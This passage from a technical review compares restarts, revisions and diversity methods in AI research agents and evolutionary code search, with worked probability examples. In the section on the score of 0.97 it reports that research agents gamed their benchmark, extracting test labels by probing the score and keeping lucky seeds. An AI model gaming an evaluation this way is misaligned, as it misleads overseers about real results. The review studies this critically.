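An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose each study always gives a reassuring result if the agent is safe, and does so half the time if the agent is scheming. If the odds start even, ten independent reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory shared by all ten studies is false, and that all ten would then be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and an eleventh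 reassuring result based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this, because people might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. They don't measure how often such errors occur in agents' research, but they propose finding out by giving non-experts tasks that experts can grade and seeing which errors get through.

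*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from a team at Anthropic and UC Berkeley, responds to part of this argument. The team had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, out of small models. They considered this work comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". For each fault, the agents optimised a combined score on three to five benchmarks, which fell to zero if any one benchmark failed to improve. For all ten faults, the best methods also improved the result on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

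The reply is sound but incomplete. A persuasive write-up cannot raise a benchmark score, so the agents have less opportunity to benefit from a reviewer's weaknesses. But someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, which Bowkis and colleagues list among the hardest tasks. This decision matters because, in the experiments, the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark. For some benchmarks, a language model grades the answers, which is less objective than running a test. Anthropic also notes in its summary that very rare or very new faults may have no benchmark, and that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

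A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more careful. It drops the word "reliably" from the title and now contrasts evaluations specified in advance with open-ended human judgement, without mentioning objectivity. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and they thank Bowkis for feedback. The two groups no longer seem to disagree about much. Benchmarks make a known fault harder to overlook but offer little protection against a wrong idea of which faults to look for.

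### Checks that can reach a shared error

Testing the premise is the practical check with the most direct evidence. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) have a model rewrite a solution as a series of states. Every change between states must have a stated justification: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. An unnoticed assumption then shows up as a change without a justification.

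They tested this on 95 proofs with planted errors. Judges that checked each step caught 90.6% of the hidden premises, compared with 62.5% for judges that assessed the whole proof. Those percentages fit 29 and 20 out of 32, so the samples were small, but the pattern matched their prediction. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, which are visible in either format.

Nothing in the request supports the gap program's assumption that the readings are in time order, so a step-by-step judge should flag it. If the request wrongly stated that the readings were sorted, the judge would probably not flag the assumption, because it would count as given. The method can also miss a misreading at the start, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least".

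Real data can still refute a premise that everybody accepts. With the line `assert t == sorted(t)` at the start, the program stops the first time a reading arrives late. A programmer can write that line knowing only that the program depends on the order, without knowing the correct gap. The robustness check in the experiment by He and colleagues also did not rely on the false premise.

Solving the problem before reading the draft protects a reviewer from inheriting the draft's structure. The experiments by Ning and colleagues support this for weak drafts in code. But if the same model solves the problem again from the same prompt, this removes only the anchoring, and the model's preference remains. A person who knows the station, or a model with different information, is more likely to help. It may be hard to get people to make a habit of solving the problem first. In *Rethinking Code Review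 Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at a Swedish company, developers generally preferred to get the AI's review at the start rather than ask for it when they wanted it.

Rejected branches are useful if at least one of them lacks the error. At a 5% success rate per attempt, this happens in 81% of runs with 32 attempts. Few reviewers will read 32 programs, though. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one scientist said of a serious fault in a published paper's code that a "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". It takes less effort to run all the candidates on shuffled or otherwise unusual inputs and look only at the cases where they disagree. Given 0, 10, 5, some would return 10 and others 5, and a person would only have to decide which answer is right. Researchers could easily test whether reviewers catch more errors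 when they can see the rejected attempts.

Rerunning the search is better at revealing an error than at ruling one out. If a task has one right answer and two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but runs that agree may do so only because they share a prompt, a verifier or a model preference. There is a 60% chance that ten fresh attempts at the gap program would all assume time order. A rerun is a much stronger check when its start differs in the thing that might be wrong. For the gap program, that could mean starting from a draft that sorts its input and testing it on data from a day when the connection dropped.

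## What is gained by starting from several different points

When a search has gone wrong, the next model call can revise the current draft or write a new one without the old one in its context. A revision keeps the work done so far, often including the wrong approach. A restart discards that work and samples a new draft from the model. The better choice depends mainly on how often each reaches a sound approach.

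### Restarts against revisions

Suppose a new draft has a sound approach with probability q, each revision of an unsound draft reaches one with probability e, and revision never loses a sound approach. A system that divides n calls among m chains writes m drafts and makes n − m revisions. The chance that at least one chain reaches a sound approach is then

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

If a new draft reaches a sound approach with probability q = 0.2 and a revision does so with probability e = 0.03, then with ten calls, one chain succeeds 39% of the time, two chains of five calls 50%, and ten restarts 89%. Replacing one revision with a restart multiplies the chance of failure by (1 − q)/(1 − e), so revising is better by this measure only if e exceeds q.

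For the gap program, the success rates of restarting and revising are closer. If 5% of new drafts sort the readings, and 3% of revisions add sorting to a draft that lacks it, ten new drafts will include one that sorts 40% of the time, while one draft revised nine times will end up sorting 28% of the time. Seeing a failed test on the readings 0, 10, 5 would probably raise the success rate of each revision far above 5%, though a new draft could use the same test.

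The formula leaves out the time that a sound approach needs before it works. If it takes three more calls in the same chain, ten one-call restarts never finish anything. The formula also treats every task alike. Suppose q is 0.4 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, where every new draft has the same blind spot. The average is still 0.2, but restarts now fail on the whole second half, while revision can still succeed there if e stays at 0.03. The table shows how both changes affect the result:

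| Plan for ten calls | Original assumptions | Three more calls needed | Half the tasks with q = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chain | 39% | 33% | 39% |
| Two chains of five | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| Ten restarts | 89% | 0% | 50% |

These figures also count a run as successful if any chain has a sound approach. With ten candidates, a verifier still has to pick the right one, a step that a single chain doesn't need.

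Drafts and revisions can also differ in cost. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, show that with a large enough budget, the best way to spend it is on the kind of attempt with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

where p is an attempt's chance of success and c its cost. For equal costs, the original assumptions give 0.223 for a restart and 0.030 for a revision. Restarting is therefore better value until a new draft costs about 7.3 times as much as a revision. If a draft took an hour and a revision five minutes, revising would be the better use of time.

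### Equal budgets in practice

Dong and Shigida also compared three ways to spend up to $2 per problem on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The first was to make separate attempts of a single call each. The second was one long run of a coding agent that could execute and debug its programs, and the third was three shorter agent runs with a third of the money each. The separate attempts solved the most problems at every budget.

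The contest's own judge checked the solutions, and one accepted attempt was enough, so there was no need to pick the best of many candidates. Anchoring also seems to explain only a small part of the agents' failures. When GPT-4.1 classified the weaknesses in the failed runs, it labeled 7.4% as repeated small changes to a wrong strategy and 19.3% as inefficient algorithms.

Repeated sampling also did well when no judge revealed the right answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* compared it with seven other methods at equal token use, testing small Qwen2.5 models on two mathematics benchmarks. None of the seven reliably beat repeated sampling, and they did reliably worse in ten of the 36 comparisons. Two of them were revision loops: Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, and a version of Reflexion that always made the model reflect and retry. At 7 billion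 parameters, the two loops still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than repeated sampling.

Best-of-n also did badly when the model itself picked the winner. The experiment drew eight samples per question and compared the model's choice with the most common answer among the same eight, so only the selection method differed. The most common answer beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks at 1.5 billion parameters, and by 5.3 and 17.3 points at 3 billion. At 7 billion, the advantage was 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. The smallest model chose the first candidate about three quarters of the time. These results are a reason to be wary of small models as judges of their own work, but they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Taking the most common answer also requires short answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for programs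 or essays.

Revision works better when the model gets new information. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares five independent samples with up to five rounds of repair, each using an error message, on short programming tasks. Stronger models gained more from the error messages, while weaker ones gained more from the variety of samples. In the formula, a capable model has a higher e when it is told what went wrong. The two conditions also used different temperatures, which may explain part of the difference.

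Even without feedback, a restart can throw away useful work, and it often will if the system has no evidence of a fault in its first attempt. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing a model's own partial reasoning with starting again, at the same total budget. Continuing had the higher success rate in all nine properly matched comparisons, with a median advantage of 0.31. The partial reasoning mostly saved tokens and did not make new problems solvable. Kim and colleagues found that wrong beginnings do harm, but they chose attempts that they knew to be wrong, so the two results are compatible.

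*LLM4LLM* (2026) gives an example in which restarting led to a faster program. GPT-5.4 had 15 attempts to speed up a sequence of operations on a graphics chip. Without restarts, it kept returning to programs that combined only the last few operations and took about 8 milliseconds. With restarts and the same number of attempts, it combined the whole sequence and produced a program that took 1.42 milliseconds. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the method.

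### Nine research agents, one direction or many

If restarts tend to repeat the model's preferences, a search may need starts that someone has deliberately made different. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested this with teams of nine research agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings and code with the others. Their task was to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, and the score was

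(result of the method − result of the weak model) / (result with correct labels − result of the weak model)

A score of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23.

In one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. That team reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. The other team had no separate directions and progressed more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, this second team ended at almost triple the human score, or a little under 0.69.

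To measure how far the agents spread out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, including self-training, data filtering and "other". They then computed the entropy of the families in use at each moment:

H = −sum over families of p × log₂ p

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the agents are spread across families, where p is the share of agents working in each family. It is 3.17 bits when nine agents work in nine different families, and 0.99 bits when seven work in one family and the other two each work in a family of their own. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, while the agents with different directions stayed spread out.

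The result fits the idea that varied starts help, but each condition had only one team. The agents read each other's findings, so they don't count as nine independent trials. A direction may also help because it contains a useful hint, even if every agent receives the same one. Giving all nine agents the same good direction would have separated the two explanations.

More detailed starting points did much worse in preliminary runs, in which Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas before the work began. Many of the ideas again involved self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many others sounded principled but did not work. Agents committed to such an idea kept spending computing time on it after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else. A vague direction starts an agent in a different area but leaves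 it free to choose the approach.

### What the score of 0.97 leaves out

Some agents used tricks that none of the researchers had foreseen. Because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered correct labels from the test by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task where they had to predict whether programs were correct, they ran the programs.

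Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But even honest agents will partly fit their work to a test they can use without limit. A team that explores more widely may also find more ways to exploit the score, so the gap between the two teams may not be entirely due to better research.

The best method transferred fairly well to two other kinds of data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences caused the weak result. They also note that the agents'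 ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

### A follow-up in which varied directions did not help

Four months later, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from either breadth or human guidance in agents that trained faults such as sycophancy out of small models. They gave 30 runs one idea each from an experienced researcher and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, and how broadly the agents explored was unrelated to how well they did. FML-bench also found almost no relation between the number of solution families and improvement.

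The agents also settled on one method for each fault. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of their methods against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The later one used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every run began with a survey of literature in which the dominant methods were already established. The human ideas were specific, and the agents had to implement them faithfully before moving on. This made the ideas more like the prepared ones that had failed earlier than the vague directions that had worked. Perhaps the agents also had little to gain from variety because the standard methods were good.

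The later experiment comes close to testing the effect of changing the first draft. Runs that started from human ideas reached about the same scores as runs that did not, so the starting idea seems to have had little lasting effect on performance. The instructions may be part of the reason, since they allowed an agent to abandon its idea after a fair try.

### Prompts, personas and forced novelty

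The simplest way to get different starts is to ask for them. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared several ways of asking for product ideas for college students. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of two ideas:

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
| --- | --- |
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four vendors, pooled | 0.763 |
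| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o after two requests to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o with one idea per session | 0.452 |

The requests for bolder ideas backfired. Many of the revised products gained similar features, particularly scents, so the model seems to rely on familiar ways of making an idea bold. A hundred ideas can each become more unusual and still end up alike if they all change in the same way.

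The last row is more relevant to restarts. Sessions without access to each other's ideas produced the least diverse set of all, probably because each one returned the model's most likely idea. A model that lists many ideas in one session has its earlier ones in context and can avoid repeating them. Restarts remove anchoring to earlier drafts, but they also remove this information.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish variety between sessions from variety within them. People and models each proposed ten fitness products per session. GPT-4o then sorted the products by setting, the need they met and form, using a total of 28 categories. Sorting by category makes the measure less sensitive to wording than embeddings are.

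The first ideas from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7 categories on average, compared with 14.3 for ten people. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2, so better models do not necessarily produce more varied starting points.

Random personas of ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised GPT-4o's figure to 14.1. Within each session, however, each further idea added fewer new categories with a persona (0.88) than without one (1.02). The persona stays in the context and influences every later idea, so a method that varies the starting points can narrow the ideas that follow.

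Deng and colleagues reduced this narrowing by having the model list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then write them out. When they also gave the model a persona, each further idea added 1.07 categories, and 83 sessions produced 240 different combinations of categories, compared with 196 for people.

This prompt also asked for bolder ideas, yet it increased diversity, probably because the model saw all ten titles at once and had to make them differ from each other. Writing the ideas in one batch may account for some of the gain, since the gain over personas alone was smaller when the model wrote the ideas one at a time.

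Prompts borrowed from human creativity methods have limits as well. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts, most of them drawn from techniques such as brainstorming and design thinking, on five models. Simple prompts made the ideas more original, but different models still produced similar ideas. Pooling several vendors' models, which worked well for student products, may therefore help less on other tasks.

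A system can also force novelty by rejecting familiar proposals. In two extra runs by Chen and colleagues, agents could pursue a method only if a model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods performed at least as well as the earlier ones on the target benchmarks. But in a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Forcing novelty moved the search away from the model's usual approach, but whether the new approach was better depended on the task.

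Another option is to generate candidates freely and choose a varied set. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, used this to suggest one research direction to each of 95 researchers. Their system repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest value of

fit − λ × similarity to the closest direction already chosen

where λ sets how much similarity counts against a candidate. Compared with choosing the best fit for each researcher separately, this lowered the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the fit score. A search could choose which drafts to develop in the same way. But a language model scored the fit, and embeddings measured the similarity, so the method could still select several different-looking drafts with the same error.

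These studies of product and research ideas measure how varied the starting points are, but not whether a search from them ends with a better result. Variety helps only if it changes the part that is wrong. In the gap program, that part is the assumption that readings arrive in time order. Prompting the model to write as someone who maintains weather stations might lead it to handle readings that arrive late. Asking for a more creative program would probably change the code's style and leave the assumption in place.

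### How communication can undo varied starts

Agents that start from different points may become more alike once they talk to each other. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a joint research proposal. They ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics and measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct items in a set.

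Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08 for variety, while groups of experts from different fields scored only 4.65. Groups with a senior leader also scored low. Despite their varied backgrounds, the experts produced more uniform proposals, perhaps because each group compromised on the same safe generalities. The low variety probably comes from the structure of the discussion rather than seniority itself, since senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when everyone took part as equals. A model judge rated the experts' proposals higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the junior groups.

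Larger groups added little variety. The Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Initial variety was highest when agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's. Splitting them into subgroups made disagreement last longer.

Researchers disagree about why such groups of agents converge. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) treats each agent's final belief as a weighted average of everyone's initial beliefs. Under this model, the initial beliefs always affect the result, and a group can never become more confident in an answer than its most confident member was at the start.

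Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, observed groups that did exactly that. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their answers over five rounds. In each round, every agent saw its own last answer and that of one neighbour. In some runs, the probability given to the correct disease rose above every agent's starting value. To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a second pull to the usual one towards a neighbour:

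new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (b − old opinion)

The constants α and β set the strength of the two pulls, and b is a belief that draws the agent back whatever the other agents say. Because b pulls towards the same point whatever the agent answered first, it acts as a model preference, although the paper calls it a hidden anchor.

If all three agents share the same b and β, the pulls between neighbours cancel out in the group's average, and each round leaves 1 − β of the distance between that average and b. The fitted values of β averaged about 0.34, so after five rounds 0.66⁵, or about 13%, of the distance would remain. A group that began at an average of 0.4 with b at 0.8 would end at about 0.75. Starting the agents with different opinions would make little difference to where they finished.

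The evidence for this account comes mainly from one model. When Pokharel and Dantu predicted runs they had not used for fitting, the hidden belief explained 44% of the variation in Llama-3.1-70B's changes of opinion, while the averaging models explained about 5%. On average, the hidden belief predicted Qwen3-32B's changes no better than simple averaging did, and it did much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The study used only ten medical cases, too few to show how common either pattern is.

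Communication can also help a search. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum where their agents shared results, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%, although each figure comes from a single run. The nine agents with different directions in the earlier experiment also shared a forum and stayed spread out. The forums carried measured results and working code, so an agent could learn what had worked without having to reach agreement with the others. The evidence favours letting agents write and test their first drafts separately and share the results afterwards.

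## How a search can abandon a poor approach midway

Even a search with several different starts can spend most of its budget on an approach that will never work. To abandon that approach, the search needs a sign that it is failing and a way to keep the old work from shaping later attempts. The search can also abandon a sound approach too early, because such an approach may need several rounds of repair before it scores well. Existing methods change what the model sees, which solution the search extends, which candidates it admits, or when an agent may commit to an edit.

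### Clearing old trials from the context

Many evolution systems add a summary of each trial to the prompt for the next one. Most trials fail, so the prompt soon fills with failures. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) suspect in *PACEvolve* that these records lead the model to propose more ideas of the same kind. This is plausible, since models change their answers more readily when their earlier answers are hidden. The direct evidence is weaker. In searches for an equation that describes an oscillator's motion, runs that had not found a good equation within the first few rounds rarely found one later. Early luck evidently matters, but the records are only one possible reason why.

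The PACEvolve system separates ideas from experiments. For example, adding momentum to the optimizer is an idea, and trying one momentum setting is an experiment. The system keeps up to five ideas, and a model drops the least promising when there are more. Once an idea has more than 20 experiments, the model condenses their results into a short summary. A separate log records every experiment so the system does not run the same one twice.

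This pruning improved the average and the best of ten runs compared with appending every summary, but the worst runs still made little progress. Yan and colleagues explain that pruning removes ideas that score badly, so if the search is stuck on its best idea, that idea stays in the prompt and keeps influencing new proposals.

Some records of earlier attempts are worth keeping. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LineageEvo, a system that evolves formulas to predict stock returns. It keeps short notes on which edits helped or harmed each lineage, along with general notes for the whole search. On Chinese stocks, the average rank correlation between the formulas' predictions and later returns was 0.0512 with all the notes, 0.0390 with only the general ones and 0.0384 with none. Notes about a formula's own ancestors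 were therefore useful, at least after a model had condensed them.

### Going back to an earlier point

PACEvolve also backtracks when progress stalls. For a score where lower is better, it measures each improvement as a share of the remaining distance to a target:

R = (previous best − new best) / (previous best − target)

R is zero in rounds without an improvement. The system keeps a running average m, updated every round:

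new m = 0.85 × old m + 0.15 × R

The system intervenes when m falls below 0.001. If m is just above that threshold, an improvement that closes 10% of the remaining distance to the target delays the intervention by about 17 rounds, and one that closes 1% delays it by about five. The rule needs a known target, such as zero error, and many tasks don't have one.

To backtrack, the system returns to an earlier state and discards the context added since. It picks the state at random, weighted heavily toward early rounds. If the probability of returning to round t is proportional to t^−1.5, as the published exponent suggests, a search that stalls at round 100 returns to one of its first five rounds 73% of the time.

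This removes most of what the search has added, but the new attempt still begins close to the first draft. In the gap program, backtracking might delete the comments and the check for empty lists while keeping the assumption about time order. The explicit rollback used for misread requests at least included an instruction for the model to drop its earlier assumptions.

Backtracking eliminated the worst results among the ten runs. It also made the best runs slightly worse, because the search had less of its budget left for refining good ideas. The complete PACEvolve system, which also exchanges programs between two populations, had about one-fifth the average error of OpenEvolve, the best of the other systems. All the systems used the same main model and 1,000 rounds, but PACEvolve also makes extra model calls to classify, select and prune ideas. The experiment covered only one equation. Yan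 and colleagues added the components one after another, so it does not show what backtracking would achieve alone.

### Separate populations and archives

Some systems evolve several populations, called islands, with only occasional contact between them. This lets an island develop an approach that would lose to the current leader in a shared population. These systems usually replace the worst islands with copies of the best on a fixed schedule, whether or not the worst ones are stuck.

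When an island stalls, PACEvolve chooses at random between backtracking and combining the island's solution with one from another island. The odds depend on how much of the distance from its start to the target each island has covered. The formula gives a 99% chance of backtracking when two islands have each covered 10%, and a 99% chance of combining their solutions when both have covered 90%. If the stalled island has covered 20% and the other 70%, the chance of combining is 83%.

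In the oscillator experiment, this exchange improved the average result. With two islands instead of one, PACEvolve also found faster programs on 13 of 16 graphics-chip tasks. On one of the other three, its program took 0.713 milliseconds, compared with 0.309 for the program from a single island. But in an exchange, a stalled island usually combines with one that is well ahead, which spreads the leader's approach to both islands, along with any mistake the tests miss.

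An archive can preserve variety without separating populations. It groups candidates into cells by chosen features and keeps the best candidate in each cell, so an unusual program can survive even if its score is low. How well this works depends on the features. An archive for the gap program that groups candidates by length and number of loops could fill ten cells with programs that all assume their input is in time order. It could also discard a program that sorts its input because a faster one has the same length and number of loops. Grouping candidates by their answer to the readings 0, 10, 5 would keep both approaches, but someone has to think of that test. OpenEvolve's archive uses length and edit distance, and its many variants in FML-bench stayed close to the starting program.

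### Budgets for each lineage

When a search picks parents by score alone, the descendants of one draft can take over. Liu and colleagues measured this in a pool of 50 formulas that grew from ten starting formulas. Without a rule to balance the lineages, the pool was as concentrated as one with only 1.5 equally large lineages, but the same kind of count for structures gave 37.9. The varied structures could therefore be mistaken for a range of approaches, even though most of the pool came from one or two starting formulas.

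LineageEvo chooses a lineage before it chooses a formula within it:

P(lineage) = 0.8 × its share of quality + 0.2 × its share of smallness

A lineage's quality is the score of its best formula, and its smallness is 1/(number of formulas + 1). The search divides each lineage's quality and smallness by their totals across all lineages to get the shares. Suppose one lineage has 40 formulas that all score 0.05, and another has a single formula that scores 0.04. The smaller lineage then has a 55% chance of supplying the next parent. If the search instead picked individual formulas in proportion to their scores, that chance would be 2%.

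With this rule, the pool was as balanced as one with 8.6 equal lineages. The number of structures rose only to 41.9, so counting structures would have missed most of the change. The correlation with later returns rose from 0.0381 to 0.0512, although this test covered only the Chinese market. The drawback is that some of the budget always goes to small lineages, however poor they are.

EvoTrias, the system that Ai and colleagues built, adjusts lineage budgets as a run proceeds. A model first writes several one-line directions, usually four, and replaces any that would lead to the same strategy as another. Each direction produces a first program, whose descendants form a lineage. The search then favours lineages that have received less than they deserve:

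priority = deserved share / (actual share + 1/N)

N is the number of candidates so far. A lineage's deserved share depends mainly on its best score, with a small adjustment for how often its programs improved on their parents. With 20 candidates, a lineage that deserves 20% of them but has only 10% gets a priority of 1.33, while one that deserves 50% but has 60% gets 0.77.

In one run on a programming problem, the search made 8, 16, 18 and 3 further attempts in the four directions. The last direction started with a score of 17.83, ahead of two of the others. Its three further attempts scored 17.47, 17.47 and 28.74, while the other directions eventually passed 92. Ai and colleagues present this as a case where a competitive start lost its budget because later attempts did not sustain their improvement.

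The neglected direction had not clearly failed, though. Its best descendant beat all four initial programs, the highest of which scored 23.47. If each attempt in a sound direction had a 20% chance of a breakthrough, three attempts would all fail to produce one 51% of the time. Testing whether the rule was right would require more attempts in that direction.

The number of starting directions had a larger measured effect. On a task about filtering noisy signals, runs with four directions averaged 0.733, with a standard deviation of 0.006, while runs with one direction averaged 0.676, with a standard deviation of 0.055. Without the adjustments to the budget and other choices during the run, the average was 0.693. The wider spread with one direction is what one would expect if a single draft anchors the search, since the result would then depend on how good that draft was. With three runs per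 condition, the comparison is only suggestive.

An EvoTrias run of 50 attempts cost about $41 on average across seven mathematical tasks. EvoTrias uses a coding agent for every proposal, which takes more tokens than the single model calls of simpler systems. On the signal task, its lead over AdaEvolve, one of these simpler systems, was 0.037 when both made 50 proposals and 0.006 when both used the same number of tokens.

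Ai and colleagues also tested letting the coding agent choose the parents, write the shared notes and decide when to change direction, with the full history of the run available. This version scored 0.639 on the signal task, compared with 0.760 when these decisions followed fixed rules, and its runs used 19% to 28% more tokens. This seems to conflict with the success of Malena, the agent that ran its own search on machine learning competitions. One difference is that Malena worked in a single long session, whereas this agent had to reread a growing history for every new candidate.

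### How many tries a new approach needs

If the best score in EvoTrias has not risen over several successive windows of results, a model reads the history and proposes new directions. AdaptiveSearch, the agent that broadens its search on stagnation, has a similar trigger. A new direction can score badly because the approach is wrong or because its first program has a bug, so EvoTrias gives each one two attempts, both starting from the best program available at the time.

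One run shows why the second attempt matters. The task was to place 14 points so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the largest. The search had stalled at 0.9931, on a scale where 1 matches AlphaEvolve's published result. One of the new directions replaced the approximate objective used in earlier programs with exact constraints. Its first attempt scored 0.9452, and its second scored 0.9994, the run's best score so far. A system that evaluated the direction by its first program would have dropped it. Three of the run's nine new directions raised its best score, which ended just above 1.

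Suppose each program written for a sound approach has a 50% chance of failing because of bugs. One try then misses the sound approach 50% of the time, two tries 25% and four tries 6%. But if only one in ten new approaches is sound and each gets the same number of tries, 90% of the tries go to approaches that cannot work. The reason for a failure can help determine whether to try an approach again. A program that runs correctly and still scores badly is stronger evidence against an approach than a crash, which is only weak evidence.

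Making many attempts is expensive. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten programming contest problems. Generating many more programs raised the agent's average performance from 1,264 to 1,879, moving it from the top 47% of human contestants to the top 7%. The cost per problem rose from $11 to $100. The extra programs included more than second tries at failed ideas, so these figures are only a rough guide to what such tries would cost.

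PACEvolve's log prevents the system from repeating an experiment that is already on record, so the system may never retry a good experiment that failed because of a fixable coding error. It may still test the same idea in other ways.

### Which candidates the search admits

A novelty filter compares each new candidate with earlier ones and rejects those that are too similar. Ai and colleagues credit part of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency to its control of novelty. A filter that compares text might wrongly reject a gap program that changes only the line that sorts the readings, and wrongly admit a copy of the old program with new names and comments.

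PACEvolve instead has a model check whether a proposal relies on the same concept as an earlier one and, if so, merge the two. This should catch an old idea that has been reworded, but it depends on the model's judgement of which differences matter. Yan and colleagues did not test this step separately from the pruning.

*Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* compares the answers that unfinished lines of reasoning are leading to. The search pauses each line, adds words such as "The final answer is", and has the model complete the answer. It then compares the model's internal activations for these answers. The researchers tested this on responses to an arithmetic puzzle, measuring how often two responses with the same kind of solution were rated more alike than two with different kinds. Embeddings of whole responses ranked the pairs correctly 57% of the time,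 barely better than chance, while activations for the answers alone did so 92% of the time.

From several possible continuations, the search repeatedly admits the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × confidence − α × similarity

Confidence measures how much probability the model assigned to its own answer, and similarity is measured against the closest continuation already admitted. The weight α sets the trade-off between quality and difference. Suppose one continuation has a confidence of 0.98 and a similarity of 0.95, and another has 0.90 and 0.60. The search ranks the second higher whenever α is above about 0.19.

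With Qwen3-8B, 16 answers from this method covered 69.1% of the kinds of solution to the puzzles, compared with 61.8% for ordinary sampling. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.5% compared with 95.6%, but rose to 98.1% when α was zero, so that only confidence counted. The search took 1.46 times as long as drawing 16 ordinary samples. It used about as many tokens as 29 ordinary samples, but found more kinds of solution than those 29 did. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, raising the sampling temperature alone nearly matched the search, finding 67.0% of the kinds compared with 69.3%, at almost the same accuracy.

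Using the model's confidence to measure quality is risky when the model has a blind spot, because a familiar mistake can score higher than an unusual but correct approach. This might also explain why all 16 answers to one puzzle were 6 × 4 + 2 − 2. The benchmarks also reward having several good answers. On a problem with only one good answer, the penalty for similarity would push the search away from that answer after accepting it once.

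### Holding back edits until the agent has evidence

Most of these methods rely on scores or on the model's own confidence. If every test list is in time order, the gap program's score can keep rising without the stall that would make the search reconsider its approach. ECLoop instead checks whether a coding agent has looked at the relevant evidence before changing anything.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, describe how it works:

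1. A model reads the reported problem and the structure of the code, then lists what the agent should examine before it edits or submits. One condition might be to read every function that calls the one it wants to change.
2. ECLoop matches each condition to particular files and functions. It drops any condition that it cannot check.
3. As the agent works, ECLoop records which files it has opened and which commands it has run. It shows the agent which conditions remain.
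4. If the agent proposes an edit or submission too early, ECLoop holds it back and lists the missing evidence. After three holds on the same target, it lets the action through.

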